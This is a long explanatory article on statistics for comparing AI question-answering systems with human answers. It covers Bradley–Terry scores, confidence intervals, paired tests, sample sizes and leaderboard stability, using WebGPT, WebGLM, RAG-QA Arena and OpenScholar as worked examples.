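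The scores follow in two steps. First, pick any answer as the zero point, for instance the human answer H, and define the score of A as the natural logarithm of its odds against H:

s(A) = ln[p(A, H)/p(H, A)]

Then compare A with B by way of H. The odds of A over H are e^s(A), and the odds of H over B are e^(−s(B)), so the odds of A over B are e^(s(A) − s(B)). Converting odds back into a chance gives the model's formula:

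p(A, B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 corresponds to a win rate of 50%, 1 to about 73% and 2 to about 88%. Nakano and colleagues used the same scale for WebGPT's scoring model.

The formula can also be derived by assuming that an evaluator perceives each answer's true quality plus a random error, and chooses whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, the result is exactly Bradley–Terry. If they follow a bell curve, the result is the slightly different Thurstone–Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues explain that a Gumbel distribution arises when the overall impression is the strongest of many small ones, and a bell curve when it is their average. The two models usually give very similar results, so researchers needn't know which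 assumption about the errors is right.

### Fitting the scores to votes

Real votes rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so researchers choose the scores that make the collected votes most likely. At the best fit, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

In the four-question example, H won five of its eight contests against the other two top-three answers, P won four and Q won three. If P's score is 0, the best fit gives H a score of about 0.34 and Q about −0.34.

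| Contest | Actual win rate | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| H over P | 50% | 58% |
| P over Q | 50% | 58% |
| H over Q | 75% | 67% |

If P is level with both H and Q, the model must also put H and Q level, which the votes contradict. The fit therefore changes all three win rates, spreading the disagreement across the contests while keeping each answer's total wins the same. In the circle of A, B and C, each answer has the same number of wins, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every contest.

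The fit fails when all five answers are included. R and S never beat H, P or Q, so moving the two groups' scores further apart always makes the votes slightly more likely, and no finite scores fit best. Hamilton and colleagues state that, however the systems are divided into two groups, a system in each group must have beaten a system in the other at least once. A small study can easily fail this condition if one system is very weak.

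When every pair of systems is compared equally often, as in a joint ranking, Bradley–Terry scores put the systems in the same order as win counts. The model is much more useful when the pairings are uneven, because a win over a strong system then raises a score more than a win over a weak one. Public rankings use the model for this reason. The company LMArena publishes the code behind its rankings, which fits the model and reweights the votes so that systems with fewer comparisons are treated fairly.

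The published scores look different because Arena converts them to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. On January 29, 2026, the scores of 19 search assistants ranged from 1008 to 1224. By the Elo formula, that 216-point gap means the top model would beat the bottom one about 78% of the time.

The basic model doesn't allow for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes two solutions, which are to give each side half a win or to use the Davidson model, which adds a separate chance of a tie. When *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) ranked systems by automatic measures, many ties made the basic model's scores almost indistinguishable, and the scores took many more comparisons to settle. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties when updating the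 scores worked slightly better than counting them. On the search votes, it raised the share of outcomes predicted correctly from 46.3% to 47.3%, even though the outcomes to predict still included ties.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested the model, which gives each system a single score, on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots. On average, the model fit these votes very well. After allowing for chance, the misfit was about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which is roughly the error of predicting 50% when the true rate is 52%.

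Bradley–Terry does less well for systems that resemble each other. In 1.8 million Arena votes, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, and contests between different sizes from one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. The proposed explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so people compare them on those details alone. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, but it matters when using the scores to predict how a new version will do against the old one.

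### WebGLM's win rates against humans

Liu and colleagues report each system's win rate against the human answers in their blind ranking. The odds and scores in this table are calculated from those rates, with the human answers' score set to zero.

| System | Win rate against humans | Odds | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 45% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| WebGLM, 10 billion | 43% | 0.75 | −0.28 |
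| Perplexity.ai | 21% | 0.27 | −1.32 |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 18% | 0.22 | −1.52 |

If each of the 200 questions had one ranking, WebGLM beat the human answer on 86 questions and the larger WebGPT beat it on 90.

The rates also give the human answers' average rank. Assuming no ties, the human answers beat the four systems 55%, 57%, 79% and 82% of the time, an average of 68.25%. By the equation for the average win rate, their mean rank was 2.27 out of five. They beat every system more often than not, but on average more than one system's answer ranked above them. If evaluators could call ties and Liu and colleagues counted only wins, the human answers beat each system less often than these percentages suggest.

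Liu and colleagues use these rates to compare the systems with each other, and conclude that WebGLM "definitely" beats Perplexity.ai and the smaller WebGPT and almost draws with the larger one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the rates into predictions for direct contests. The larger WebGPT's odds against WebGLM are 0.82/0.75, or about 1.08, so it should win 52% of the time. WebGLM's odds against Perplexity.ai are 0.75/0.27, or about 2.8, so it should win 74% of the time. By the same calculation, WebGLM should beat the smaller WebGPT 77% of the time.

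These predictions depend heavily on the model's assumption, because two systems' win rates against a third party only loosely limit their win rate against each other. WebGLM beat the human answer on 43% of questions and Perplexity.ai did so on 21%. On at least 22% of questions, then, WebGLM ranked above the human answer and Perplexity.ai ranked below it, so WebGLM beat Perplexity.ai. On the rest, either system could have won every time. Without the model, WebGLM's win rate against Perplexity.ai could be anything from 22% to 100%. For the larger WebGPT against WebGLM, the range is 2% to 100%.

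Ordinary-looking rankings can produce such differences between predicted and actual rates. In the four-question example, the model uses P's 50% and Q's 25% against the human answer to predict that P beats Q 75% of the time, but the actual rate was 50%. Researchers who have complete rankings should therefore use the direct rates, which Liu and colleagues also chart for every pair of answers. Predicting from results against the human answers is mainly useful when two systems never appeared in the same study, but then the questions and evaluators may also differ.

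Based on the win rates against humans, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the larger WebGPT beats the smaller one 79% of the time. The true figure could well be higher, given the finding about similar models, because these are two sizes of the same system.

### What gets lost on the way

Unlike the rankings, a win rate doesn't show which questions a system won. P's 50% against H could come from winning every question about science and losing every question about history, which someone choosing between them would want to know. A win rate also doesn't show how much the evaluators agreed with each other.

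The most important information a win rate leaves out is the size of each preference. Suppose evaluators also scored the usefulness of every answer from 0 to 10. On three questions, the system gets 7 and the human answer gets 6. On the fourth, the system gets 0 because its advice is dangerous, and the human answer gets 9. The system's win rate is 75%, but its mean score is 5.25 and the human answers' is 6.75, because each one-point win counts as much towards the win rate as the nine-point loss.

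Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably people prefer one system's answers, not how much better they think those answers are. If a new version of a system gave the same answers as the old one with the spelling mistakes removed, careful evaluators might choose it nearly every time. Its win rate and Bradley–Terry score would both be very high, even though the typical difference between the answers was small.

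The rankings can't restore this information, because the number of places between two answers depends on what else is in the set. On question 1, P and Q are two places apart only because H is between them. Without H they would be one place apart, although neither answer would have changed. A gap of three places therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference than a gap of one, and *WizardLM* discards the size of the gap anyway when it reduces its rankings to wins, losses and ties.

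To learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another, researchers have to ask them and then use those ratings. Nakano and colleagues asked for degrees of preference, but they trained WebGPT's scoring model only on which answer was better or whether the two were equal. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes a way to keep more of this information when several models have nearly the same average score. The method weights each person's vote by the strength of the preference and builds the ranking from the strongest preferences first, without allowing circles such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, the models stay tied.

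## How precise is a win rate?

A win rate from 200 questions can easily be several percentage points too high or too low by chance. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for their ranking, but a reader can work one out from the number of questions. The calculations below assume that one evaluator ranked each set of answers, without ties.

### The standard error

Count each question on which a system beats the human answer as 1 and every other question as 0. If the system's true win rate is W, a result is 1 − W away from it with probability W, and W away from it with probability 1 − W. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore

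W(1 − W)² + (1 − W)W² = W(1 − W)

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far a win rate typically falls from its true value:

SE = √(W(1 − W)/n)

The standard error of WebGLM's 43% win rate is √(0.43 × 0.57/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the 95% confidence interval is 43% ± 6.9 points.

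| System | Wins against the human answer, out of 200 | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 90 | 45% | 38–52% |
| WebGLM | 86 | 43% | 36–50% |
| Perplexity.ai | 42 | 21% | 15–27% |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 36 | 18% | 13–23% |

The "true value" here is the win rate over a hypothetical, unlimited set of similar questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models. An interval for only the 272 questions on OpenAI's page could be about half as wide, because the study covered most of them.

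The simple formula is unreliable when a win rate is near 0% or 100%. It gives a system that won ten contests out of ten a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to keep winning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from 72% to 100%. For WebGLM the two methods give almost the same result.

Published error bars can also be misread. Nakano and colleagues draw theirs one standard error either side of WebGPT's win rates, so the bars should contain the true value only about 68% of the time. Doubling their length gives an interval of about 95%.

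The upper end of WebGLM's interval is almost exactly 50%. If evaluators liked WebGLM's answers and the human answers equally, a split at least as uneven as 86 to 114 would occur about 6% of the time. This chance is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The larger WebGPT's split of 90 to 110 has a p-value of about 0.18. The study therefore doesn't firmly establish that evaluators preferred the human answers to either system's.

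A p-value should normally count uneven splits in both directions. When search assistants beat a model without web search by 126 votes to 90, Arena's researchers reported p = 0.009, which matches a test that counts only splits in favor of search. Counting both directions gives about 0.017. That result is significant either way, but counting only one direction would lower WebGLM's p-value from 0.06 to 0.03, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

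### Two systems on the same questions

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes as the convention on Chatbot Arena. This check is too cautious. For example, win rates of 43% and 53%, each from a separate set of 200 questions, have overlapping intervals even though the difference is significant (p = 0.04).

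If both systems answered the same questions, a comparison can be more precise still. Some human answers are excellent and beat almost any system, while others are poor and lose to almost any. These questions raise or lower both win rates together, so they add little uncertainty to the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger when the two systems tend to win and lose on the same questions. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data, and recommends a paired analysis wherever possible.

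McNemar's test is the usual paired test for wins and losses, and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models on the same problems. The test counts only the questions on which one system beat the human answer and the other lost to it. If the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to have won any of these questions.

The larger WebGPT had 90 wins and WebGLM had 86, so the number of questions that only WebGPT won must be exactly four more than the number that only WebGLM won, whatever those two numbers are.

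| Only the larger WebGPT beat the human answer | Only WebGLM did | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 51 | 47 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 86 | 0.82 |

The best case for WebGPT is a 4 to 0 split, where it does better on four questions, worse on none, and the systems get the same result on the other 196. Four fair coins all land the same way 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.125. Adding one question to each side makes the split more even and raises the p-value, so a four-question lead can't be significant however often the systems agree.

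Liu and colleagues write that WebGLM performs "comparably" to the larger WebGPT. Their study did not distinguish the two, but that doesn't show they are equally good. If the systems' results were unrelated from question to question, as in the third row, the 95% interval for the difference would run from 8 points in WebGLM's favor to 12 points in WebGPT's. To show that two systems are about equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

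The evidence for WebGLM's lead over Perplexity.ai is much stronger. Even in the least favorable case, in which the two systems never beat the human answer on the same question, the split is 86 to 42 and the p-value is about 0.0001. Perplexity.ai leads the smaller WebGPT by only six questions, which is significant if the split was 6 to 0 (p = 0.03) but not if it was 7 to 1 (p = 0.07).

Researchers with the full rankings can also test the direct win rate between two systems against an even split.

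### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose a system's true win rate is 50% + δ. To be significant, the observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, so δ must equal 2.8 standard errors. Near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√n. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (2.8 × 0.5/δ)² = 1.96/δ²

The 80% is the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Some researchers prefer 90%, for which Lee gives the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ².

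| True win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many comparisons. A study with 200 questions, like Liu and colleagues', can reliably detect a 60% win rate but will usually miss a 55% one.

Many differences between chatbots are smaller than that study could detect. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, Lee found that 17.6% had win rates within ten points of an even split. Lee concludes that an inconclusive result often means researchers collected too few judgments, not that the models are equally good.

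Lee advises starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate a system's margin over 50%. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, so the full study needs about 731. But a win rate from 50 comparisons has a standard error of seven points, more than the six-point margin. If the true margin is three points, the study needs about 2,900 comparisons, and if it is twelve, it needs about 180. It is safer to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the sample size from that.

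Collecting more judgments on the kinds of question that best separate two systems saves effort only if a few kinds account for most of the difference. Lee proves that it helps little when all kinds separate the systems about equally well, as they mostly did in the chatbot votes.

### When 600 rankings are worth only 300

If three people rank the answers to each of 200 questions, the study has 600 rankings, but they aren't independent. For example, an excellent human answer will probably win all three times. The standard error formula assumes independence, so using n = 600 would make the win rate look more precise than it is.

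With m results in each group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor for three evaluators is 2, and the 600 rankings give about as much precision as 300 independent ones. If the three always agree, ρ is 1, and the second and third evaluators add no precision. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which estimates this correlation from the data. On DROP, a test that asks many questions about each text passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

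Rankings by the same evaluator may also be correlated, because one person may consistently favor short answers or a particular system's style. If the fifteen people who rated answers for Liu and colleagues also split the 200 rankings evenly, each did about 13. Even a correlation of 0.05 between rankings by the same person would then widen WebGLM's interval from 36–50% to 34–52%. The problem could be greater in WebGPT's data, because five contractors supplied about half of them.

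*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of tests of emotional writing in several languages, shows how much the choice of sample can matter. Three annotators scored eight systems, which made 28 pairs. The study found significant differences in 19 pairs when it treated the items as the sample, but in none when it treated the annotators as the sample. All three annotators favored the same system in only five pairs. The systems may still differ in quality, because a sample of three people can reveal only very consistent differences. But the 19 significant results might not hold up with three other annotators.

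Adding questions can't fix a shortage of evaluators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each person's habits across items raised the ideal number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that clustered standard errors, a common correction for grouped data, come out too small when there are few groups. If one person did all the rankings, no calculation could show how another person's would differ.

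The bootstrap is a flexible way to allow for groups without a special formula. For a study with 200 questions, it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the study, allowing repeats, and keep all the rankings that belong to each one.
2. Recalculate every win rate, and every difference between two systems, from this new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

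Each sample uses the same questions for all systems, so the comparison stays paired. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compares people and language models on questions about short stories, uses this method with 10,000 repeats. It draws whole stories from the set of 221 rather than individual items from the 2,415 based on them. *MuSeToM* notes that its intervals don't cover differences between its few human evaluators and the wider population. A study with enough evaluators could resample them too.

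Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for Bradley–Terry scores, which have no equally simple formula. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply it to the scores in *SciArena*, a platform where researchers compare long, cited answers to scientific questions. They use only 100 repeats, so the ends of the interval depend on the two or three most extreme results on each side, and more repeats would make them steadier.

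### Ten comparisons at once

Testing all ten pairs of answers raises the risk of a false positive. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests from the same rankings aren't independent, but the risk is still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 10 tests each p-value must be below 0.005. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Holm's method reduced the number of significant pairs from 19 to 13.

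The correction must cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore tests every pair of models and corrects for all of those tests before returning any results.

Confidence intervals need the same adjustment for all ten to be right at once 95% of the time. WebGLM's would widen from 36–50% to 33–53%. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds rankings from such intervals. It places one model above another only when the data support it, and otherwise leaves their order undecided. It finds that many apparent differences in rank disappear.

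### Do evaluators make mistakes or have different tastes?

WebGPT's evaluators agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Suppose each pair of answers has one right verdict, and each evaluator independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

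(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

This gives e ≈ 0.16, so each evaluator would choose the wrong answer on about 16% of pairs. If T is the win rate that perfect evaluators would produce, the observed rate is T(1 − e) + (1 − T)e, which can be rewritten as

observed rate − 50% = (1 − 2e)(T − 50%)

Random errors thus pull every win rate towards 50%. With e = 0.16, the observed margin over 50% is 68% of the true one. WebGPT beat its human contractors 56% of the time, so its true win rate would be about 59%. The confidence interval doesn't include this shift, because it measures only how much the observed rate varies from sample to sample. Errors also make small differences harder to detect. A true win rate of 55% would appear as 53.4%, and detecting it would take about 1,700 comparisons instead of 780.

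But the disagreement is probably not all random error. If it were, an evaluator who judged the same pair twice would contradict their earlier choice as often as a second person would. Zhao and colleagues checked this on 400 pairs of answers. Experts agreed with a colleague in a closely related field 82% of the time, and with their own choice from at least two weeks earlier 94% of the time. About two-thirds of the disagreement between experts therefore seems to come from stable differences between people. Some experts may have remembered their first choice, which would exaggerate this share. Stable differences can also include mistakes, since someone with a misconception about the subject will probably still have it two weeks later.

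If WebGPT's evaluators were as consistent as these experts, each would make a random error on only about 3% of pairs, and the corrected win rate would be 56.4%. The 59% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. To the extent that evaluators disagree because their tastes differ, there is no single right verdict to recover, and the 56% needs no correction. It is the chance that, for a randomly chosen question, a randomly chosen evaluator prefers WebGPT's answer.

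On a public platform, the person voting also knows what they wanted from the question. Arena's researchers had three experts judge 100 conversations, and the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers expected some disagreement because many of the questions had no single correct answer.

How much extra evaluators help depends on why evaluators disagree. If all errors are random and each evaluator is wrong with probability e = 0.16, the majority verdict of three people is wrong 7% of the time. But if the three disagree because their tastes differ, taking a majority verdict only hides the disagreement.

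### How few votes can change the leader?

The order of the top models can be unstable even with many votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley–Terry scores, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Changing the leader among Arena's search assistants required removing 61 votes.

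The most stable chatbot votes came from MT-bench, where 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) had to be removed to change the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert evaluators and 80 carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a leader with a larger lead is harder to displace whoever the evaluators are.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also found that reversing three votes changed the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data. Their method had to remove five votes where Huang and colleagues' method removed two, so such counts are not always the true minimum. They also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the other by enough that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about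 13 times as many changes on average.

Both studies chose the votes that would disrupt the ranking most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which models are strong and which are weak, even when the order of the top two depends on a couple of unusual votes. Deliberate manipulation is a greater risk, because a manipulator can choose which votes to cast.

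WebGLM's place behind the larger WebGPT could be reversed just as easily. WebGPT beat the human answer on 90 of the 200 questions and WebGLM did so on 86, so WebGLM would have placed higher if evaluators had ranked the human answer above WebGPT's on five more questions.

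## What does a win rate against humans measure?

A win rate against humans compares a system with the particular people who wrote the human answers. Nakano and colleagues found that evaluators preferred the largest WebGPT model's answers to those of paid contractors, who had used the same browser, 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A tie counts as half a win in both figures. The model was the same, so the 13-point difference must come mainly from the writers or from how evaluators judged the answers.

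### Paid contractors and Reddit users

On the question about "bad" words, for example, WebGPT's answer was compared with a top Reddit answer that recommends a podcast about swearing and adds that curse words and swear words are different things. The Reddit answer doesn't answer the question, so raters should prefer almost any relevant paragraph.

The contractor's answer is a stronger competitor. It discusses how courts treat offensive speech, then gives the history of two kinds of slur, with citations. But most of the answer is about those slurs, and it repeats a source's implausible claim that certain racist comparisons go back "hundreds of centuries", which would mean tens of thousands of years.

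Contractors took about 15 minutes per answer. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. It told them to write relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy sources. The Reddit users were volunteers who could choose how much effort to put in.

Nakano and colleagues give four reasons for trusting the comparison with contractors more than the one with Reddit answers. When comparing against contractors, evaluators could check facts against sources, had clearer criteria and were less able to tell who wrote each answer. Some Reddit answers also contained links that evaluators were not allowed to open, which may have lowered those answers' ratings.

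The fourth reason is that the Reddit answers served a different purpose. People go to the forum for original, simplified explanations, but the researchers did not want evaluators to reward those qualities. A homemade analogy could therefore help the person who asked and still lose to a researched paragraph. Many questions on the forum also get only a few low-effort replies.

The 56% is therefore better evidence of how well WebGPT did the task it was trained for. The 69% comes from a comparison closer to the choice people had in 2021, when someone with such a question could read the top Reddit reply but was unlikely to hire a researcher.

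The text-only browser also restricted the contractors. It removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question. This stopped both the contractors and the model from copying an existing answer, but the contractors might have written better answers with an ordinary browser. Nakano and colleagues describe the 56% as showing "human-level usage of the text-based browser", which is narrower than claiming human-level answers.

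Two studies that both use Reddit answers may use different ones. Nakano and colleagues contrast their 69% with 23% for the earlier system by Krishna and colleagues, which is that system's 14% of wins plus half of its 18% of ties. But Krishna and colleagues' volunteers compared the system with the longest human answer, while WebGPT's evaluators saw the highest-voted one. The longest answer is unlikely to be a one-line podcast recommendation, so WebGPT may have been compared with weaker answers.

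### Why did WebGPT score only 45% in another study?

In the ranking by Liu and colleagues, published answers from the largest WebGPT model beat the human answers 45% of the time. With 200 questions, the 95% interval is 38–52%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the 56%.

Liu and colleagues do not say who wrote their human answers, how long the writers took or what they could consult. The two examples they print are the 90-word answer about black screens and a 42-word answer to why something seems to go by faster the second time you watch it. The 42-word answer is that the brain recalls the earlier memory, so people grasp the content quickly. WebGPT's answer to the same question is more than twice as long and offers two theories, one about being absorbed in a task and the other about having fun. Neither addresses watching something twice, so an evaluator could reasonably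 prefer the short answer.

Neither human answer mentions a source, but this is weak evidence about how the writers worked because Liu and colleagues removed the citation marks from every answer.

Several differences between the studies could have lowered WebGPT's win rate:

- **The writers.** Liu and colleagues' writers may have been better than OpenAI's contractors, although the two printed answers don't suggest it.
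- **The sources.** OpenAI's evaluators could see the sources when they compared WebGPT with contractors, but Liu and colleagues' could not. This removed one of WebGPT's strengths. It can't be the whole explanation, because WebGPT won 69% of its comparisons with Reddit answers without showing its sources.
- **The criteria.** OpenAI had selected WebGPT's answers with a scoring model trained on its own evaluators' choices. Liu and colleagues' evaluators may have cared more about style. In the separate ratings, the largest WebGPT was the least fluent of the four systems, at 2.46 out of 3, and the most repetitive.
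- **The number of answers.** Evaluators who see five answers may notice different faults from those who see two.
- **The questions.** Liu and colleagues used questions from OpenAI's demonstration page, which may have been harder or easier for WebGPT than those in OpenAI's own tests.
- **The ties.** If Liu and colleagues allowed ties but counted only wins, 45% understates how well WebGPT did.

The published results do not distinguish between these explanations. One way to test the first would be to repeat Liu and colleagues' ranking with the contractors' answers in place of the human answers, changing nothing else.

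### The same content as a list and as a paragraph

*RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. It compared language models' answers with human answers to questions from seven fields, including finance, technology and biomedicine. In an earlier project, people had marked short answers in the relevant documents, usually phrases of up to 16 words. For six of the fields, hired writers then combined all the marked phrases for a question into one coherent paragraph, adding other details from the documents where they helped. The biomedical paragraphs came from an existing dataset.

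Three evaluators judged each pair of answers, and the majority verdict counted. If there was no majority, the result was a tie. Every comparison used the same 700 questions. Evaluators put truthfulness first, then helpfulness and completeness.

| Comparison | Model preferred | Human answer preferred | Tie | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against the list of phrases | 78.1% | 13.7% | 8.1% | 82% |
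| GPT-4 against the paragraph | 29.9% | 59.1% | 11.0% | 35% |
| Mixtral against the paragraph | 31.7% | 54.4% | 13.9% | 39% |
| Llama 3 against the paragraph | 24.0% | 65.0% | 11.0% | 30% |

GPT-4's win rate fell from 82% to 35% when the human answers changed from lists to paragraphs, although people had chosen the main content in both cases. A report could have given either number as GPT-4's win rate against human answers.

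The paragraph writers had a large advantage over the models. They saw every relevant document on one page, with the answers highlighted. The models received only the five passages that a search program ranked highest, each up to 100 words long, and had to reply "I couldn't find an answer" if none helped. GPT-4 gave that reply to 15.8% of the questions in the full test set. If the share was the same among the 700 questions and every such reply lost, GPT-4's win rate on the rest was about 42%. Part of its deficit therefore came from the passages it received rather than the quality of its writing.

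Better material doesn't seem to explain everything. Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the highlighted phrases for 100 questions and asked it to combine them as the writers had. Their language specialists rated the human paragraphs higher for completeness (91% to 75%), citation accuracy (89% to 66%) and helpfulness (48% to 35%). But specialists had already checked a tenth of each batch of human paragraphs for quality, returning the whole batch for rework if fewer than 90% of the checked answers were acceptable. Han and colleagues don't mention giving GPT-4 a second attempt.

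The paper's best-known figure is that the strongest model, GPT-4o, beat the human answers 41.3% of the time. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, not human evaluators, and GPT-4o received ten passages instead of five. With five, it won 36.9% of the time. All of these models are now obsolete, but the effect of changing the human answers doesn't depend on how current the models are.

### Experts with an hour per answer

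Asai, He and colleagues (2024) used much more qualified writers to test OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million open-access scientific papers and writes answers with citations. The writers were 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, all with at least three years of research experience and several published papers. They wrote 108 questions about recent work in their own fields, then answered them. They could use Google and academic search engines but not language models, and took 56 minutes per answer on average.

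Sixteen experts compared these answers with answers from two versions of OpenScholar and from GPT-4o without search. Twelve of the experts had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. One to three experts judged each pair, spending about five minutes on it.

| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 39% |
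| OpenScholar with an 8-billion-parameter model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 57% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 73% |

Asai and colleagues count only wins, so they report 51% for the smaller OpenScholar system, although evaluators preferred the human answer only 37% of the time. With ties counted as half a win, as in WebGPT's results, the rate is 57%. If each question had one verdict, the 95% interval for that rate would be 48–66%, so the smaller system's lead could still be chance. The larger system would clearly win, with an interval of 65–81%.

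The experts wrote much shorter answers than OpenScholar did. In the 2024 paper, the smaller system's answers were 2.0 times as long as the human ones, and the larger system's were 2.4 times. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that in the later journal version, the human answers averaged 424 words and the two systems' answers averaged 706 and 1,447.

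To check whether length explained the result, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the larger system's answers to an average of 333 words. Evaluators preferred the shortened answer or called a tie on 75% of questions, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. The system's lead therefore doesn't depend on the length of the final answer. It may still depend on writing a long draft first, because a summary can keep the best parts of a wide search. The researchers did not test the opposite case by giving experts time and instructions to write longer answers.

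The experts' answers also received very different ratings depending on which system's answer appeared beside them. The gaps the paper reports imply that evaluators rated the human answers useful about 84% of the time beside GPT-4o without search, 63% beside the smaller OpenScholar and 58% beside the larger one. Differences between evaluators may explain some of this. But a thorough answer can make a short one look inadequate, so even a separate rating of the human answer may partly reflect the answer beside it.

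*Nature* has since published the study, as announced in February by Ai2, a research institute that helped build OpenScholar (*Now in Nature*, 2026). Nature Asia (2026) summarises the result as a preference for OpenScholar "around 50% to 70% of the time" and repeats the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

The comparison is older than its publication date suggests. The experts wrote their answers by September 2024, and the stronger version of OpenScholar used GPT-4o. Today's research agents could do much better, as could experts asked for a full report. The recent votes collected by Arena, by Zhao and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues compare systems with each other, so they don't show how today's agents compare with experts.

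### What does 50% mean?

A 50% win rate means a system matched the people in the study, but not necessarily people in general, who also differ from each other.

WebGPT's results give a rough idea of how much. Its odds were 56 to 44 against the contractors and 69 to 31 against the Reddit users. Dividing the second odds by the first gives the Bradley–Terry prediction for a contest between the two groups of people:

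(69/31)/(56/44) ≈ 1.75

The contractors should therefore beat the Reddit users about 64% of the time. This is only an estimate, because the two comparisons had different evaluators and instructions. Still, the contractors, who are human, would probably win more than half the time, so a win rate above 50% against Reddit answers doesn't by itself mean "better than human".

A 50% win rate can also be an average of very different results. Suppose an expert wrote half of the human answers and a hurried amateur wrote the other half. A system that beats the expert 20% of the time and the amateur 80% of the time would have a win rate of 50%. If the expert had written three-quarters of the answers, the same system would score 35%.

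Liu and colleagues describe WebGLM's 43% as "approaching human-level QA [question answering] ability". Without knowing who wrote the human answers, a reader can't tell whether "human-level" means the level of a specialist or of someone writing down the first explanation that came to mind.

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT to imitate contractors using the browser. They would not normally expect imitation alone to give it a win rate above 50% against the same contractors, though a model might exceed that by copying the contractors' usual behavior without their occasional lapses. They take WebGPT's 56% as a sign that the further training on human preferences was essential.

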